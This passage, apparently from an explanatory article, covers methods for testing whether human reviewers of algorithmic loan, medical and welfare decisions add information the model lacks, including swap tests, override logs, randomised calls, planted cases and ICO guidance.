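A more serious doubt is whether admission itself affected the outcome. A patient is more likely to get urgent treatment in hospital than at home, and Alur and colleagues counted that treatment as proof that admission was right. They point out that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that they could see readmissions. Both facts reduce the problem, but a patient whose bleeding stopped at home would still count as correctly discharged, even though doctors might have treated the same bleeding in hospital.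 The researchers acknowledge that their method does not handle decisions that change outcomes.

### What counts as a match

A lender can pair applicants by all the model's inputs or only by its score, and this choice changes what the test measures. If two applicants have identical inputs, a reviewer who tells them apart has reviewer-only information. If only their scores match, she may be reading the bank records better than the model does. That is still useful, but a developer could get the same benefit by improving the model.

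Exact matches become rare when a model has hundreds of inputs. Near matches are less reliable, because the reviewer may be responding to the small difference between the two files. Alur and colleagues calculate how much this can raise the risk of a false positive, and recommend other statistical tests for models with many inputs.

A reviewer can also pass the test by using information that isn't legitimate. One who guesses applicants' backgrounds from their accents would pass if accent happened to be related to repayment in that town, so the organisation still has to ask reviewers what information they used.

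### Finding the cases where a person helps

A reviewer may have useful information about one kind of applicant and none about the rest. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to identify where her judgement helps. They choose a set of models that an organisation could realistically use, then divide past cases into groups within which each model's predictions have at most a slight relationship with the outcome. The models therefore cannot meaningfully distinguish between cases in the same group.

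Within each group, the method fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement. To predict the outcome of a new case, it applies the formula for that case's group. If the person's judgements had no relationship with outcomes in that group, the formula gives them no weight.

Alur and colleagues prove that, compared with any model in the set, this reduces the average squared error in a group by at least

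4c²

minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Here c is the covariance between the person's judgements and the outcomes in that group, which is zero if the two are unrelated.

In the earlier loan example, 30% of applicants with records like the painter's default, and a call identifies the cause correctly 80% of the time. Then c is 0.06, and the squared error falls from 0.210 to about 0.196. The formula is probably more useful to the lender than the size of that reduction. Applicants whom the reviewer believes had a one-off problem default 18% of the time, and the others 42%, so she can use these rates to decide how far to move from the model's estimate.

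The main test of the method compared eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients (29.6%) as having a collapsed lung, and so cleared none of the healthy people among them. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those healthy people and detected 84.0% of the collapsed lungs in the group.

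The radiologists had only the X-rays, so this result isn't evidence about reviewer-only information. Alur and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what doctors who could also examine the patient might add. But the comparison may overstate what the radiologists added. The correct answer for each X-ray was the majority view of five other radiologists, who may share some of their habits. The algorithms also gave only yes-or-no answers, and more detailed risk scores might have separated some of the 148.

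In a second test, the people did have more information than the model. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had escaped, while the model had 33 features taken from each photograph. The model was right 72.2% of the time and the best set of human guessers 67.3%. Even so, people's guesses helped to predict the outcome among groups that the model rated alike.

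A lender could use this method to decide which applicants to telephone. It should then check the result on new cases, because someone who searches enough groups will eventually find one in which the reviewer was lucky. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a recession could make last year's groups misleading.

### From information to better decisions

A reviewer can pass the swap test with information too weak to use. In the loan example, a call that identified the cause only 60% of the time had no marginal value. But applicants who the reviewer believed had a one-off problem would still default less often than the others (26% against 34%), and the test would detect the difference given enough pairs.

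*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a check that measures the information by how much it could improve results. It compares the best average payoff anyone could achieve using only the model's features with the best achievable using those features and the decisions people made. If the second is higher, people's decisions must reflect something that isn't in the features. In the loan example, the difference equals the marginal value of the call.

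This check gives the reviewer little credit for noticing information the model had but used badly, unlike Guo and colleagues' measure, which is based on a model's *decisions*. The check is therefore closer to a test of information that only the reviewer has.

The lender can estimate it in the same way as the earlier measure, by comparing statistical models trained with and without the reviewer's first judgements. The lender first needs to sort complicated inputs such as images into broad categories, because a model can otherwise memorise them. But if the categories lose a detail visible in the image, a reviewer who noticed it will seem to have private information when she only looked carefully.

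### Logs and the outcomes of overrides

All these methods need records that many organisations don't keep. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends logging every override and the reason for it. To show whether the reviewer had information of her own, each entry should state the fact that led her to override the model, where it came from, and whether she knew it before she saw the score.

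"In hospital in April, letter seen, working again since June" gives the lender a fact that the model lacked and that someone else can check. "Income too low" relies on the applicant's income, which the model already had, and "seemed reliable" is an impression that nobody can check. The lender can count how many overrides rest on each kind of reason and ask a second person to verify a sample. It should keep similar notes on some accepted recommendations, since a reviewer may often hear about hospital stays but override the model because of only a few.

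Good reasons can still produce bad decisions, so the lender also has to track what happens to applicants. Suppose the reviewer approves 100 applicants whom the model rated at 30% risk of default, and 18 default. She may have chosen well, or the model may have overestimated the risk of everyone with such records. To find out, the lender needs to compare them with similar applicants whose refusals she accepted, but it has no outcomes for those applicants because of the selective-labels problem.

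A lender could find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. If 42% default, as in the example, each loan loses an average of 1.1 units, so 100 loans lose 110. Each of the reviewer's overrides earns 0.1 units on average, so it would take 1,100 overrides to pay for the experiment. Much smaller loans would reduce the cost. A child protection agency can't ethically leave suspected abuse uninvestigated for the sake of a comparison, so it has to rely on outside records, as the Colorado trial did.

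### Giving the extra information at random

The most direct way to learn whether a telephone call helps is to call a random selection of applicants and compare the results with those of the rest. If reviewers choose whom to call, they call the applicants they are already unsure about, who differ from the others in ways the records may not show.

The comparison should also allow for the effect of paying more attention. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that an AI had relied on improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words improved it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. A lender that gives reviewers a 15-minute call with the applicant in half the cases should therefore give them 15 extra minutes with the file in some of the others. Otherwise it can't tell whether the applicant's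 answers or the extra time made the difference.

Small benefits take many cases to detect. With a call that is right 80% of the time, the average gain is 0.05 units, but the result for one applicant ranges from a gain of 1 to a loss of 4. The lender would need to call roughly 5,800 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,450 hours of calls. Most organisations can't run a test this large for every fact, and should save it for the expensive ones.

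Withholding information may also be unfair to the people in the comparison group. Withholding it is easier to justify when the lender can't call everyone, since a lottery is a reasonable way to decide who gets a call. When the information is already on file, a second reviewer can judge a sample of cases without it while the first makes the actual decision with everything available.

### Planted cases

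An organisation can also create test cases whose correct answer it already knows. A member of staff plays an applicant whose bank records match the painter's, and the model recommends refusal. If the reviewer calls, the applicant describes a hospital stay and can produce a letter. The hospital stay is decisive but isn't among the model's inputs, so a reviewer who only studies the records and the score won't find out about it.

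One such case is a poor test by itself, because a reviewer who believed every story would pass. The lender should pair it with another that has identical records but an explanation that should not change the decision, such as a vague story with no evidence. A reviewer who always accepts the model's decision, or always overrides it, gets one case in each pair right. Only a reviewer who responds to the facts will regularly get both right, since tossing a coin for each case would do so in just a quarter of pairs.

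Planted cases avoid the problem of missing outcomes, and 20 pairs might be enough to identify a reviewer who isn't examining the cases. But they test only the kinds of facts the designers thought of, and real applicants may seldom have such clear explanations. Reviewers may also recognise the planted cases and take more care with them. The lender should tell its staff that some cases are planted, without saying which, and keep those cases out of the data it uses to train the model.

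The ICO's toolkit has a related suggestion, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information when the human disagrees with the AI. It does not specify whether the misleading information should go to the reviewer or into the system, so an organisation would have to design the exercise itself.

### The ICO's advice on monitoring

According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output is a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An organisation whose figures move outside its target levels might temporarily increase human scrutiny, or make sure it has the lawful basis and safeguards that automated decisions need.

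Because of the second condition, the ICO doesn't treat agreement alone as a failure. A lender with an excellent model can have a very low override rate if its reviewers can show how they reached their decisions. But demonstrating that human involvement was not tokenistic emerged as a key challenge for employers at a discussion the ICO held for its recruitment report.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 gives the opposite warning about reviews that people request after an automated decision. If reviewers regularly change those decisions, the system may be faulty. Both warnings are sensible reasons to investigate, but neither includes a way to tell whether the reviewer or the model is at fault.

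The ICO's advice and the swap test can also give different results for the same reviewer. A reviewer who reads every bank record carefully and explains each decision has genuinely assessed the output, but she will fail the swap test if she has no information beyond the records. A reviewer who judges applicants accurately but can't explain how would pass the swap test, but her employer would struggle to show a regulator that she had assessed anything. An organisation that wants both legal protection and better decisions therefore needs the log as well as the outcomes.

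Planted cases and sampled files are ways to measure review, but the draft guidance doesn't accept spot checks as a substitute for it.

### When the model learns from the reviewer

A log of reviewers' good reasons for disagreeing with the model also shows ways to improve it. The ICO suggests that if people's challenges regularly change decisions, an organisation might include the corrected decisions in new training data, collect better data, or change the model's features. These options can have very different effects.

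Suppose the lender retrains its model on its new loans but doesn't add the reason for missed payments as a feature. Of 1,000 applicants with records like the painter's, the reviewer approved the 500 who she believed had a one-off problem, and 90 of them defaulted. The lender has no outcomes for the other 500. The training data doesn't include what the reviewer learned from the calls, so the new model estimates an 18% default rate for everyone with such a record and recommends lending to all of them. The true rate across all 1,000 is still 30%, and a lender that followed the recommendation would lose 0.5 units per applicant.

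Adding the reason as a feature avoids this, where the restrictions on health data allow it. The model can then treat the two painters differently without a telephone call. This benefits applicants because the model applies what reviewers learned to everyone, not only to those a reviewer had time to call.

Once the model's score reflects illness, the reviewer's advantage shrinks. If she used to override 100 recommendations in every 1,000, 60 of them because of illness, her override rate might fall from 10% to 4%. A manager who monitors only the rate could mistake this drop for automation bias, when it comes from an improvement in the model. The reviewer also needs to know that the score now includes illness, or she may count it twice.

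Reviewers' mistakes can get into the model in the same way, as investigators' errors may have done in Amsterdam. The ICO's toolkit warns that reviewers can introduce errors a system would not otherwise have. It recommends logging their decisions and having a process to overturn them, for example if one reviewer has made serious errors. Where the lender knows what borrowers did, it should also train the model on that rather than on what the reviewer decided.

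Each new version of the model therefore needs a new feature allocation and a new swap test using the new inputs. The two painters no longer form a pair, because only one of them reported an illness. If the reviewer can't distinguish the applicants who still match, the lender has to find new questions for her to ask, or accept that the model is now making the decision and provide the safeguards the law requires.
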